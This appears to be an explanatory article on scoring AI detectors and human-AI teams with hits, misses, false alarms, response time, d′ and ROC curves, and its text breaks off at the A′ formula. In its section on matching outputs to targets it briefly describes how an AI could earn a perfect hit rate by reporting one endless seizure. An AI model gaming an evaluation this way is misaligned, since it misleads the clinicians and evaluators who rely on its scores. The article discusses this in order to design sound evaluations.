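# Hits, misses, false alarms and response time as measures of AI performance in human-AI teams

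## The four outcomes, response time and their place in human-AI teams

Hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections are the four possible results when a detector examines a case and either reports a target or does not. The detector may be a person, a machine or the two working together. The target may be a tumour on a scan, an intruder in a network or a flaw in a program. People who evaluate human-AI teams, in which a person and an AI system work on the same task, count these outcomes to learn how often the detector misses targets and how often it raises false alarms. They usually also measure response time, which runs from a specified starting event, such as the arrival of a scan, to a specified answer. It can be measured for the AI, the person or the team.

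Typically, the AI goes through the cases and raises an alarm on some, and a person then looks at the evidence and decides. Each case therefore gets two answers, the AI's and the final one, and each answer has its own outcome. People can easily quote the AI's results as though they were the team's.

### The outcome table

The outcome of a case depends only on whether the target is present and whether the detector reported it. For example, an AI might examine 10,000 cases, 100 of which contain the target.

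| | AI raises an alarm | AI stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target present | 90 hits | 10 misses | 100 |
| Target absent | 495 false alarms | 9,405 correct rejections | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Psychology, medicine and machine learning use different names for these quantities, which makes it harder to read research from more than one field.

| Psychology | Medicine | Machine learning | In the example |
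|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | True positive | True positive | 90 |
| Miss | False negative | False negative | 10 |
| False alarm | False positive | False positive | 495 |
| Correct rejection | True negative | True negative | 9,405 |
| Hit rate | Sensitivity | Recall | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | One minus specificity | False-positive rate | 5% |

The word "sensitivity" is easy to misread because its meaning varies by field. In medicine it means the hit rate, but in psychology it usually means discrimination, the ability to tell targets from non-targets regardless of the detector's threshold for reporting. The common index of discrimination is d′.

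Each rate uses one row of the outcome table. The hit rate is hits divided by all cases with a target, 90/100, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is false alarms divided by all cases without one, 495/9,900, or 5%. In *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory*, Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) write them as conditional probabilities, the probability of a "yes" given a signal and the probability of a "yes" given only noise. They also point out that these two rates are enough, because the hit and miss rates add up to one, as do the false-alarm and correct-rejection rates. In the example, the miss rate is therefore 10% and the correct-rejection rate is 95%. Recovering the counts also requires the number of cases and the base rate, which is the share of cases that contain a target (1% in the example).

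The four outcomes assume that a target is clearly either present or absent. Parasuraman and colleagues describe a case from air traffic control where this assumption fails. Under the US rule they use, two aircraft are in conflict when they come within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of each other. A controller with many aircraft climbing and descending may treat a pair 8 miles apart as urgent, but not worry about a pair 6 miles apart in level cruise. An alarm for the 8-mile pair is a false alarm under the rule but arguably a hit by the controller's standard.

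The table also doesn't show how long a response took. An alarm that reports a burglar ten minutes after the burglar has left still counts as a hit unless the scorer has set a deadline. This is the basic reason for recording response time alongside the counts.

### Why accuracy misleads when targets are rare

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the detector got right. For the example AI it is (90 + 9,405)/10,000, or 94.95%. An AI that never raises an alarm would have a higher accuracy, 99%, because it would correctly reject all 9,900 cases without a target, even though it would miss all 100 targets.

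Accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate, weighted by how common each kind of case is, so the working AI's accuracy is 0.01 × 90% + 0.99 × 95% = 94.95%. When only one case in a hundred has a target, the hit rate can contribute at most one percentage point. The silent detector has the higher accuracy whenever the working AI makes more false alarms than hits. Both are correct on the 9,405 correct rejections, but only the working AI is correct on its 90 hits, and only the silent detector is correct on the 495 cases where the working AI raised a false alarm.

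Weather forecasters faced this problem in the 1880s. Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued 2,803 experimental forecasts, of which 100 called for tornadoes, and claimed an accuracy of 95.6 to 98.6 percent. According to a history by the US weather agency NOAA, he would have been right 98.2 percent of the time if he had always forecast "no tornadoes." Murphy, a historian of the affair, writes that checking forecasts against what happened had received relatively little attention before 1880.

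Finley's forecasts did have some value, however. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a worked example from an Australian weather research centre, applies several other scores to them. The odds of a tornado were about 45 times higher after a tornado forecast than after a "no tornado" forecast, and the forecasts improved on random chance by 36%. The Hanssen and Kuipers score is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Finley's forecasts get 52%, the example AI would get 85%, and a detector that never reports anything gets zero, as it should.

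This score has a weakness too, because it approaches the plain hit rate when targets are rare, as CAWCR observes. Together, the published tornado figures imply roughly 28 hits, 72 false alarms and 23 misses. The 72 false alarms make up most of the tornado forecasts, but they lower the score by less than three points because there were some 2,750 cases without a tornado. They would still have mattered to the people who had to act on the warnings. According to NOAA, General William B. Hazen ended tornado forecasting in 1887 because he believed that a prediction would eventually do more harm than the tornado itself.

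### From radar receivers to people with automated detectors

The modern vocabulary comes from signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar and sonar. Operators had to pick weak signals out of clutter, by eye or by ear, and after the Second World War the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan studied how they did it, according to Acoustics Today (2015). Peterson, Birdsall and Fox first used the theory in 1954 to describe electronic receivers of noisy radio signals. That same year, Tanner and Swets extended it to people trying to detect faint stimuli, and in 1966 a book by Green and Swets introduced it to psychology more broadly. Swets later helped bring it into medical diagnostics, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *John Swets*.

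Signal detection theory was attractive because it gave separate measures of how well a detector distinguishes signal from noise and how readily it reports a signal. Parasuraman and colleagues count among its advantages that a human, a machine and the two combined can all be scored on the same scale.

Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), credit Pollack and Madans with first studying the joint performance of a human and an automated detector, in 1964. Sorkin and Woods provided the detailed analysis two decades later in *Systems with Human Monitors* (1985). They were concerned with automated factories, airliner flight decks and power plant control rooms, where an automatic monitor watches a process and a human operator steps in when it raises an alarm. They modelled the operator and monitor as a single detection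 system with two noisy channels. The channels are partly correlated, so the operator and the monitor tend to make errors on some of the same cases.

Designers usually set such a monitor's alarm threshold to give the best hit and false-alarm rates for the monitor by itself. In Sorkin and Woods's model, that setting does not give the best results for the whole system, because the outcome depends heavily on how the operator divides attention and responds to alarms. This result is mathematical, not experimental, so how well it applies in practice depends on how closely real operators resemble the modelled one. But it meant that the whole system had to be measured too, since a good score for the monitor alone did not show how well the system performed.

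### Three scores for one set of cases

An evaluator can use the same outcome table to score the AI alone, the person alone, or the final decision the person makes with the AI's help. The three outcomes can differ on the same case. Whenever the person overrules the AI, for example, the AI's answer and the team's final decision are in different cells of the table.

| Target | AI | Person's final decision | AI's outcome | Team's outcome |
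|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Alarm | Dismisses it | Hit | Miss |
| Present | Silent | Reports a target | Miss | Hit |
| Absent | Alarm | Dismisses it | False alarm | Correct rejection |
| Absent | Silent | Reports a target | Correct rejection | False alarm |

How much the team's scores can differ from the AI's depends on how the team divides its work. Suppose the person in the running example opens only the 585 cases on which the AI raised an alarm. The team can then make at most 90 hits, because nobody looks at the other 10 targets. It makes none if the person has grown tired of alarms and dismisses every one. The AI's hit rate is 90% either way. If the person also searches the cases without alarms, the team may find some of the targets the AI missed, but the person will spend more time reading and may raise new false alarms among the 9,405 cases that the AI correctly left unflagged.

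The cockpit study by Wickens and Colcombe treated the alert's accuracy separately from the pilots' performance. In its first experiment, 12 student pilots used a joystick to keep a drifting cursor inside a target rectangle while they watched a small traffic display for aircraft on a collision course. An imperfect automatic alert helped them. Over 80 aircraft, its simple on-off version made 36 hits, 10 misses, 10 false alarms and 24 correct rejections, so it was right 75% of the time, with a hit rate of 78% and a false-alarm rate of 29%. The experimenters fixed those numbers in advance, then measured how long the pilots took to respond to a conflict, how well they told conflicts from harmless traffic, how well they kept up the joystick task and where they looked. The pilots responded more slowly when the joystick task was harder, although the alert was no less reliable. Response time here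 partly measures workload, and nobody could have predicted it from the alert's counts. However, more than half of the aircraft were real conflicts, whereas targets are rare in most screening or security work.

It matters whether a response time belongs to the human or the AI, just as it does for hits. In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation* (2014), Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton timed 60 students in a simulated mining task from when an automatic tone sounded to when the student clicked to check. This is a sensible measure of how people react to alarms, but it leaves out the events the automation missed, because those produced no tone. The average response time can therefore look excellent however many events the automation missed.

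Evaluators most often leave out the score of the person working alone, perhaps because measuring it requires people to work through the same cases without help. Without that score, a team result cannot show whether the AI helped. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a US expert committee, warns that a human-AI team may do worse than people working without the AI. It also describes a system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, that matched human specialists in controlled tests but then proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. An earlier chapter makes the stronger, more general claim that a team's performance does not break down into the performances of its members.

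### Where the measures stand in published lists

Hits, false alarms and response time appear in lists of measures for human-AI teams, but in scattered and sometimes odd places rather than at the top, where one might expect them.

Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues (2018), in *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)*, collected more than 100 metrics and sorted them by whether they describe the human, the machine or the team. The four outcomes appear among the team metrics, oddly described as "subclasses of false alarms", even though a true positive is not a false alarm in the usual sense. Timing metrics form a separate class, which includes the time a person takes to intervene when a problem occurs. The review then picks ten common metrics for general use, which include human and machine errors but not counts of hits and false alarms. These counts were probably left out because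 a common metric had to suit every application the review covered, including navigation and guiding tours, and a robot tour guide has no target to detect.

The ten metrics still include a measure of time, "productive time", which adds up the periods in which the machine or the human is operating. For a detection team, this is a poor substitute for response time. Damacharla and colleagues exclude planning and communication delays from it, and evaluators of such a team often want to know how long the person took to answer the AI's alarm.

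*Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a later survey, classifies the measures differently. Its machine-centric metrics include accuracy, precision (the share of alarms that are true), recall, specificity and the AI's response time. Its human-centric metrics include the time people take over a task and the delay before a pilot responds. Its team metrics include "responsiveness", meaning how quickly human or machine agents react to changes around them, and a broad category of team performance that covers accuracy and timeliness. The survey does not list misses and false alarms in the team's final decision separately. Someone who followed the scheme literally would have detailed error rates for the AI but much vaguer measures of the decisions that people act on.

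The National Academies committee says that outcome measures have traditionally been quality of performance and completion time. It lists these alongside measures of workload, trust, communication and the team's ability to recover when the AI meets conditions it cannot handle. *Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) says that efficiency and accuracy are not enough to capture how people and AI adapt to and trust each other. In a 2026 paper, Lee, at Singapore Management University, criticizes evaluation for still focusing mainly on the model's accuracy and proposes adding measures of safety, learning over time and when people rely on the AI.

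These critics have a good case against using accuracy as a single figure and against scoring only the AI, but a weaker case against the four counts themselves. Overreliance on a wrong AI, one of the failures Lee wants evaluators to catch, appears in the outcome table as cases where the AI and the team make the same miss or the same false alarm, provided both answers were recorded. The defence research institute IDA proposed a workable approach in a 2021 framework. Evaluators assess the abilities of the human and the machine, since either may cause the team to fail, and also measure what the team achieved.

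## How an AI's outputs are scored as hits, misses and false alarms

To get counts like those in the running example, an evaluator has to define the target, choose what makes up one case, establish which cases really contain a target, and match each of the AI's outputs to the true answer. Evaluators make these choices differently, which is largely why the published false-alarm figures in one field differ more than a hundredfold.

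### Defining the target and the unit

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist inspects the bowel with a camera for polyps, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Several companies sell AI that draws boxes around suspected polyps on the live video. A box might count as a hit if it surrounds anything an expert would call a polyp on the screen, or only if a pathologist confirms the growth under a microscope. Hsieh, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-Aided Detection False Positives in Colonoscopy*, reviewed studies that generally went by the endoscopist's opinion. Some of those studies also counted a false alarm when the endoscopist removed a growth and the pathologist found normal tissue. A box around such a growth would be a hit if scored by the endoscopist's opinion alone.

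The evaluator must also choose the unit to score, such as an object, an image, a video frame, a patient or an hour of monitoring. If a patient has three tumours and the AI marks one of them, scoring by patient gives one hit, while scoring by tumour gives one hit and two misses. Scoring by patient is enough for a screening programme that only decides whom to call back, but a surgeon who has to remove every tumour needs the results by tumour.

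Suppose a 20-second colonoscopy clip has 200 frames, or 10 per second. Polyp A is in view for 30 frames, disappears behind a fold and returns for 10 more. Polyp B is in view for 20 frames. The AI draws a box around polyp A for 12 frames in a row during its first appearance and around polyp B for 3 frames in a row. It also boxes the same harmless fold three separate times, for 1, 2 and 4 frames, always when no polyp is in view.

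| Unit | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object (each polyp or fold) | 2 | 0 | 1 | No natural number | 100% |
| Event (each appearance or burst of boxes) | 2 | 1 | 3 | No natural number | 67% |
| Frame | 15 | 45 | 7 | 133 | 25% |

The AI's outputs are the same in every row. The count by object shows whether the endoscopist had at least one chance to notice each polyp, and the count by event shows how often a new box interrupted the search. The count by frame mostly shows how steadily the AI keeps marking what it has found.

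*The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma* summarises a 2022 study in which Brand and colleagues scored a commercial system on 111 full-length colonoscopy videos. The system marked all 118 polyps at some point, but its hit rate per frame was only 47.73%. It also raised an average of 101 false alarms per colonoscopy, most of which lasted one or two frames. Ignoring any alarm shorter than six frames would have removed about 86% of the false alarms, but with cut-offs above three frames the system began to miss real polyps, especially flat ones.

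Reported false alarm rates in colonoscopy differ more than a hundredfold, partly because some studies count boxes that flash only briefly and others don't. Hsieh and colleagues found that trials reported 0.07 to 0.2 false alarms per colonoscopy, while studies designed to count false alarms reported 26 to 27, in one case using videos from one of the same trials. Some trials counted only boxes that followed a harmless spot continuously. The later studies also counted brief flashes, and more than 90% of the false alarms lasted under half a second.

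How two products compare on false alarms can depend on the unit used to count them. *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* (Chung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports that one system produced 2.5 times as many false alarms as the other per lesion, but 5 times as many per frame.

Published false-positive rates also differ in what they divide by, so readers need to check the denominator. According to Hsieh and colleagues, the "false-positive rate" per frame usually divides false alarms by the frames without a polyp, although a minority of studies divide by all frames. The "false-positive rate" per polyp divides false alarms by everything the AI marked as a polyp. The per-polyp rate is therefore one minus the positive predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are true. In the running example, the false-alarm rate is 5%, but 85% of the alarms (495 of 585) are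 false.

### Matching outputs to targets

An AI that detects epileptic seizures in brain-wave recordings marks when each one starts and ends, and these marks rarely match an expert's exactly. In *SzCORE*, a proposed standard for scoring such AIs, Dan, Pale and colleagues (2024) count a hit whenever the AI's interval overlaps the expert's at all, with 30 seconds of slack before the seizure and 60 seconds after it. They also merge marks less than 90 seconds apart and split marks longer than five minutes. They call their settings "somewhat arbitrary if pragmatic".

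The five-minute limit prevents an AI from scoring well by reporting one endless seizure. When any overlap counts as a hit, such an AI would have a perfect hit rate and perhaps a single false alarm, as Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues (2025) point out in *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing*. The limit splits a day-long alarm into 288 alarms, nearly all of them false. A late alarm still counts as a hit. *RobustSeiz* (2026), a framework for testing seizure detectors under noise and other disturbances, therefore also reports the delay, because doctors treat a convulsive seizure that has lasted five minutes as an emergency.

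For images, evaluators often compare boxes by intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. A common cut-off is 0.5. A box of the right size that is off to one side by a third of its width just reaches this value.

The evaluator also needs a rule for when two boxes mark the same object. One common rule, greedy matching, pairs the object with the box that overlaps it most. Under the definitions in *Metrics reloaded (2022)*, a set of recommendations for image analysis, the other box is a false alarm, even though it marks a real object, because that object is already matched.

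### Outputs that find the target but get it wrong

Suppose the cases in the running example are scans, and in 9 of the 90 hits the AI marked the wrong part of the scan. If the evaluator only checks whether the AI raised an alarm on the scan, all 90 are still hits. If the mark must be in the right place, there are 81 hits and 19 misses. The evaluator may also count the 9 misplaced marks as false alarms, which raises that total to 504. The table would then add up to 10,009 outcomes for 10,000 scans, because each of the 9 mistakes is counted once as a miss and once as a false alarm.

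*TIDE (2020)*, a tool for analysing object detectors, avoids much of this confusion by sorting mistakes into six types: wrong class, wrong place, both, duplicate, a box on background, and a missed object. According to its documentation, a wrong class or a wrong place can count as both a false alarm and a miss.

A separate column for "errors" can therefore be useful. In the example, the counts would be 81 hits, 9 errors and 10 misses. A person checking the AI's work may easily correct a wrong label on the right spot, but a mark on the wrong organ could send them looking in the wrong place. The paper needs to say whether its misses include the errors, since the miss rate here is 19% if they do and 10% if they don't.

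*From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors (2026)* evaluates missed objects separately from other errors because its method estimates the probability that a given box is wrong, and a missed object has no box. It sorts boxes into correct ones and five kinds of error, and treats a box as background if its overlap with every real object is below 0.1.

### When there is no number of correct rejections

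When an AI looks for polyps, its correct rejections cannot be counted, because nobody can list every place on the bowel wall where it could have reported a polyp but did not. *Metrics reloaded* therefore treats accuracy and specificity (the correct-rejection rate) as invalid for object detection, since both need that count.

Continuous monitoring has the same problem. An evaluator can divide an hour into 3,600 seconds and count each quiet second as a correct rejection, but the length of the slices is arbitrary and the resulting rates look excellent for almost any detector. Suppose one seizure detector raises 1.34 false alarms a day and another raises 14, each lasting 30 seconds. Their correct-rejection rates per second would be about 99.95% and 99.5%, even though nurses would have to respond to about ten times as many false alarms from the second detector.

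For this reason, Dan and colleagues leave specificity and accuracy out of their 2024 standard and report the hit rate, precision (positive predictive value) and false alarms per day. Clinicians also seem to prefer a daily count of false alarms. *Objective evaluation metrics for automatic classification of EEG events (2017)* reports that critical care staff considered a low number of false alarms per 24 hours the most important condition for accepting such software. For images, the usual equivalent is false alarms per image. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation (2023)* lists this measure and the free-response curve, which plots the hit rate against false alarms per image.

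*Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection* (Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that tested 28 algorithms on 4,360 hours of recordings from 65 patients. The developers had never seen these recordings. The entry with the best combined score found 37% of seizures, and 29% of its alarms were true. The top five entries raised between 1.34 and 14 false alarms a day. The organisers fixed the matching rules in a public standard and scored every entry with the same software, so these results are more informative than the higher ones developers had reported for their own algorithms.

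Their figures are averages over patients, and *RobustSeiz* warns that its pooled figures are not comparable with them. Suppose an AI finds nine of one patient's ten seizures and misses another patient's only seizure. The pooled hit rate is 9/11, or 82%, but the average of the two patients' hit rates is 45%.

An AI's scores can mislead when hits, false alarms and correct rejections are counted in different units. *Advanced computer-aided detection system exhibits no more false positives than experienced endoscopists*, a 2026 comparison of an AI with endoscopists on still images, counts hits per polyp, false alarms per label and correct rejections per image. If the AI put three false labels on each of 10 polyp-free images and none on another 90, the formula would give a false-alarm rate of 30/(30 + 90), or 25%, although only 10% of the images had a false alarm. The paper's formula for accuracy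 adds the number of polyps found to the number of polyp-free images with no false labels, then divides by the total number of images, so the result could exceed 100% if some images showed several polyps.

### Turning text into cases

Because a written report or code review isn't divided into cases, the evaluator first has to split it into separate findings, then match them to a list of what the text should have included. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI tools that comment on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. A language model splits the comments into suggestions and lists the problems that the developer fixed afterwards. A suggestion that matches a fix is a hit, an unmatched suggestion is a false alarm and an unmatched fix is a miss. When experts repeated 125 of the matching decisions, they agreed with the language model on 85.6%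 of them.

Fixes are also an imperfect measure of whether suggestions were right, because a busy developer may ignore a correct warning. Zhang and colleagues compared their results with a smaller test, in which experts had listed 136 problems in 50 pull requests. When ranked by precision, 11 tools came out in a fairly similar order on both tests (rank correlation 0.69). Their rankings by F1, which combines precision and the hit rate, were almost unrelated (−0.05). Some of the researchers work for companies whose tools are ranked in the benchmark.

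*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch (2026)* has a stricter matching rule. It treats each concern that human reviewers raised as a case, and two human judges decided whether the AI's review covered it. To credit the AI, a judge had to copy out the passage that raised the same concern in the same direction, which lets other people check the match.

The hardest scoring decision is how to count a finding that is not on the list of known errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) scores findings against 150 errors planted in 30 programs and documents, so a real defect that nobody planted counts as a false alarm. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) instead sorts comments into confirmed, plausible and fabricated. Suppose an AI makes ten comments, and three match the list, five are plausible but unlisted, and two are fabricated. Its positive predictive value is 30% under the first approach, and 80% under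 the second if plausible comments count as correct.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports two figures for this reason. Each of its pull requests contains one known defect, and it counts other sound suggestions separately. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the known defects, although 78.0% of its comments were useful. The best systems found about a third of the defects. A language model had first discarded defects it classed as impossible to spot from the code change alone, so these detection rates apply only to the rest. Pereira and colleagues acknowledge that a human reviewer might have caught some of the discarded defects.

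The evaluator also has to decide how to score an AI that crashes. Song excluded 14 failed runs, on the grounds that a failed call is not a review. In the seizure competition, a missing output counted as a report of no seizures, so every seizure in that recording became a miss. Song's rule suits a comparison of what models can do when they work. The competition's rule is more realistic for a system that people depend on, because the target goes unreported whether the AI crashes or overlooks it.

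### Errors in the truth

The list of targets may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues found 41 groups of similar comments, each from at least three independent families of tools, about problems missing from the experts' list of 136. Tools can share the same mistaken habits, so agreement between them is not proof, but on inspection many of the most common problems were genuine bugs. Ten tools had reported one of these bugs, and all ten reports had been scored as false alarms. At least three of the listed problems were wrong or debatable, so a tool that rightly said nothing about them was scored as having missed them. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* checked for such mistakes before testing any AI and removed 25 of 1,987 human comments because they were false.

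Experts also disagree about what they see. Kljajic and colleagues examined recordings from 79 newborns in which three experts had each marked the seizures. All three marked a seizure in 9.8% of the samples, at least two did in 12.6% and at least one did in 18.4%. The same AI outputs will therefore produce different numbers of hits and false alarms depending on how many experts must mark a seizure for it to count.

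Many researchers keep only the samples on which all the experts agree. This makes the labels more trustworthy but removes the ambiguous samples, on which an AI is more likely to fail. In a second set of recordings, all three experts marked a seizure in 1.4% of samples and disagreed on nearly as many, about 1.2%. Kljajic and colleagues recommend also testing whether agreement within the group falls when the AI replaces one of the experts, which doesn't require deciding which expert was right.

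Missed targets are harder to find than false alarms because people tend to check the alarms and not the cases the AI didn't flag. If experts in the running example checked only the 585 alarms, they would find 90 targets and no misses. If they then assumed that the other 9,415 cases contained no targets, they would report a hit rate of 100% instead of 90%.

Checking a random sample of the cases the AI did not flag can help estimate its misses, but the sample has to be large. If 10 of 9,415 such cases are targets, a sample of 1,000 has about a one in three chance of containing none of them. If the sample contains one, the estimate for the whole set is about nine misses. Medical researchers can also wait to see which patients later turn out to have cancer after a clear screen.

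Papachrysos, Smedsrud and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study benchmarking colon polyp with computer‐aided detection (CADe) software*, addressed part of this problem. They played clips from 300 colonoscopies to three commercial systems in six settings. Experts who did not know which system had drawn a box judged whether it contained a polyp, and they added polyps that the original endoscopist had missed. Hit rates per polyp ranged from 84.9% to 98.7%. A polyp that the endoscopist and every system overlooked would still not be counted, so these rates are probably somewhat too high. At least one author is affiliated with one of the three manufacturers.

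### Sampling uncertainty

Even with perfect labels, a test on 100 targets gives only an estimate of the hit rate. The simplest 95% interval takes the observed rate p and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of targets. It works badly near 100%. After 20 hits in 20 targets, for example, it has no width at all, as though the AI could never miss. The Wilson interval is better:

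(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If an AI finds 90 of 100 targets, the 95% confidence interval for its hit rate is about 83% to 94%. A perfect score on 20 targets is weak evidence of a near-perfect hit rate, because an AI with a true hit rate of 86% would find all 20 about one time in twenty (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

The false-alarm rate in the running example is much more certain, with an interval of about 4.6% to 5.4%, because it is based on 9,900 cases without a target. The hit rate would become more certain only if the test included more targets. Halving the width of its interval would take about 400 targets in total, or 40,000 cases if only 1% contain a target.

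These calculations assume that the cases are independent, but video frames are not independent. The 60 polyp frames in the invented clip show only two polyps, and an AI that misses a polyp in one frame will probably miss it in the next. Papachrysos and colleagues estimated the correlation between results for neighbouring frames and allowed for it when comparing false-alarm rates. Pereira and colleagues drew whole pull requests at random 1,000 times, keeping each one's comments together, and used the spread of the results as their interval. For seizures, an evaluator would draw whole patients in the same way, because a detector that misses one of a patient's seizures may well miss the others.

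## Separating an AI's discrimination from its alarm threshold

The example AI's hit rate of 90% and false-alarm rate of 5% both depend on how readily it raises an alarm. If its developers lowered the alarm threshold, it would find more targets and raise more false alarms, without getting better at telling targets from harmless cases. Signal detection theory converts the two rates into measures of discrimination (d′) and alarm threshold (c).

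### Two overlapping sets of scores

Many detectors give each case a score for how much it looks like a target and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Cases with a target usually score higher, but a faint tumour can score lower than a harmless shadow, so the two sets of scores overlap. The simplest version of signal detection theory treats each set as a normal distribution, or bell curve, with the same standard deviation. The hit rate is the share of the target curve that lies above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the non-target curve above it. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) point out in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that the only way to raise the hit rate while lowering the false-alarm rate is to reduce the overlap.

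The same model works for people. The theory treats a radiologist's impression of how suspicious a shadow looks as if it were a score.

In the running example, 5% of the non-target curve lies above the threshold, so the threshold is 1.64 standard deviations above that curve's mean. Since 90% of the target curve also lies above the threshold, the threshold is 1.28 standard deviations below the target mean. The distance between the two means, d′, is therefore about 2.93 standard deviations. The midpoint between the means is 1.46 standard deviations above the non-target mean. The threshold is 0.18 standard deviations above this midpoint, and that distance is c.

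The general formulas, with H for the hit rate and FA for the false-alarm rate, are:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

Here z(p) is the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.05) is −1.64. In most spreadsheets the function is called NORM.S.INV. For the example AI, d′ is 1.28 + 1.64, which comes to 2.93 with unrounded z values, and c = −½(1.28 − 1.64) = 0.18.

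A d′ of zero means that the detector cannot distinguish targets from non-targets. A positive c means a strict threshold, which requires more evidence than the halfway point, and a negative c means a loose one. Psychologists usually call the threshold the criterion, and describe a strict one as conservative and a loose one as liberal. With 100 targets, the 95% interval for the example AI's d′ is about 2.6 to 3.3.

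### One AI at four thresholds

Solving the formulas for the hit rate (H) and false alarm rate (FA) gives H = Φ(d′/2 − c) and FA = Φ(−d′/2 − c), where Φ is the inverse of z. Keeping d′ at 2.93 and changing c gives the rates the same AI would have at other alarm thresholds.

| Threshold (c) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (strict) | 67.8% | 0.7% | 68 | 68 |
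| 0.18 (as tested) | 90.0% | 5.0% | 90 | 495 |
| 0 (halfway) | 92.8% | 7.2% | 93 | 710 |
| −1 (loose) | 99.3% | 32.2% | 99 | 3,184 |

When the threshold moves from 0.18 to 0, the AI finds about three more targets and raises 215 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common targets are, how much harm each kind of error does, and how the people who receive the alarms react to them.

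One AI can have any of these hit rates, so a hit rate alone cannot show which of two systems discriminates better. Suppose a second system finds 95% of targets with a false-alarm rate of 15%. Its hit rate is higher than the example AI's, but its d′ is only 2.68. A third system has a false-alarm rate of 1% but finds only 60% of targets, so its d′ is 2.58. Without d′, the ranking is clear only when one system has both the higher hit rate and the lower false-alarm rate.

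The Hanssen and Kuipers score, which subtracts the false alarm rate from the hit rate, still depends on the alarm threshold. For the example AI, it would be 67% at the strict threshold and 86% at the halfway point, although the AI's discrimination is the same at both.

Confusing discrimination with threshold can lead people to the wrong remedy. Stanislaw and Todorov recall a 1949 address in which Garland, then president of the Radiological Society of North America, noted that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. This was puzzling until researchers found that the radiologists used different thresholds. One remedy was to read all the images with a loose threshold, then re-examine the positive ones with a strict threshold. Similarly, factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their threshold has changed rather than because they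 see faults less well.

### The ROC curve and the area under it

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The four rows in the table above are four points on the example AI's curve. To draw the whole curve, an evaluator needs the AI's scores as well as its alarms. The evaluator sorts the cases by score and lowers the threshold past one case at a time. With 100 targets and 9,900 other cases, each target moves the curve up by 1/100 and each other case moves it right by 1/9,900. Guessing produces a diagonal line, and a good detector's curve bends above it towards the top left corner, which represents finding every target with no false alarms.

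The area under this curve is a common measure of discrimination. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen non-target, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the area is Φ(d′/√2), which is about 0.98 for the example AI.

However, a team normally works at one threshold, and the area does not give the error rates there. The example AI has an area of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, but 85% of its alarms are false. Two AIs with the same area can also perform quite differently at the threshold the team uses. Suppose a third rival also has an area of 0.98, but its target scores are twice as spread out as its non-target scores.

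| False-alarm rate | Example AI's hit rate | Rival's hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72.6% | 87.5% |
| 20% | 98.1% | 97.1% |

A team that can handle only 99 false alarms in 9,900 cases should choose the rival, which finds about 15 more of the 100 targets. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, the example AI is slightly better. The area averages over both settings and many that no team would use, such as flagging half of all harmless cases. It also stays the same when a software update changes only the threshold, even if the update doubles the number of alarms people have to check. The area is useful for comparing systems before the threshold is chosen, but a team needs the hit rate and false-alarm rate at the setting it will use.

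### What the formulas assume

Stanislaw and Todorov say that d′ is unaffected by the threshold only if both sets of scores are normally distributed and have the same standard deviation. They consider the assumption of equal standard deviations especially doubtful. The third rival violates it, so its calculated d′ falls from 3.48 at a false-alarm rate of 1% to 2.73 at 20%. Someone comparing these figures might think the AI had become worse, when only its threshold had moved.

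An evaluator cannot tell from a single hit rate and false-alarm rate whether the assumptions hold. With scores, or with confidence ratings from a person, the evaluator can calculate both rates at several thresholds and plot z(H) against z(FA). If both distributions are normal, the plot is a straight line whose slope is the standard deviation of the non-target scores divided by that of the target scores. The slope is 1 when the two standard deviations are equal.

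*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) applied this test to language models by checking how well their confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones. The slopes for models trained to follow instructions were between 0.52 and 0.63, compared with roughly 0.8 in studies of human recognition memory, so the equal-spread assumption was badly wrong for these models. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, changed both the threshold and the discrimination, partly because it changed the answers themselves. Developers therefore cannot assume that a setting that changes how often an AI responds changes only its threshold.

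As with the hit rate, the usual margins of error for d′ and c are too narrow when the cases are not independent.

Some researchers avoid the assumption about bell curves by using A′, an index that needs only one pair of rates. When the hit rate is at least as high as the false-alarm rate, its formula is:

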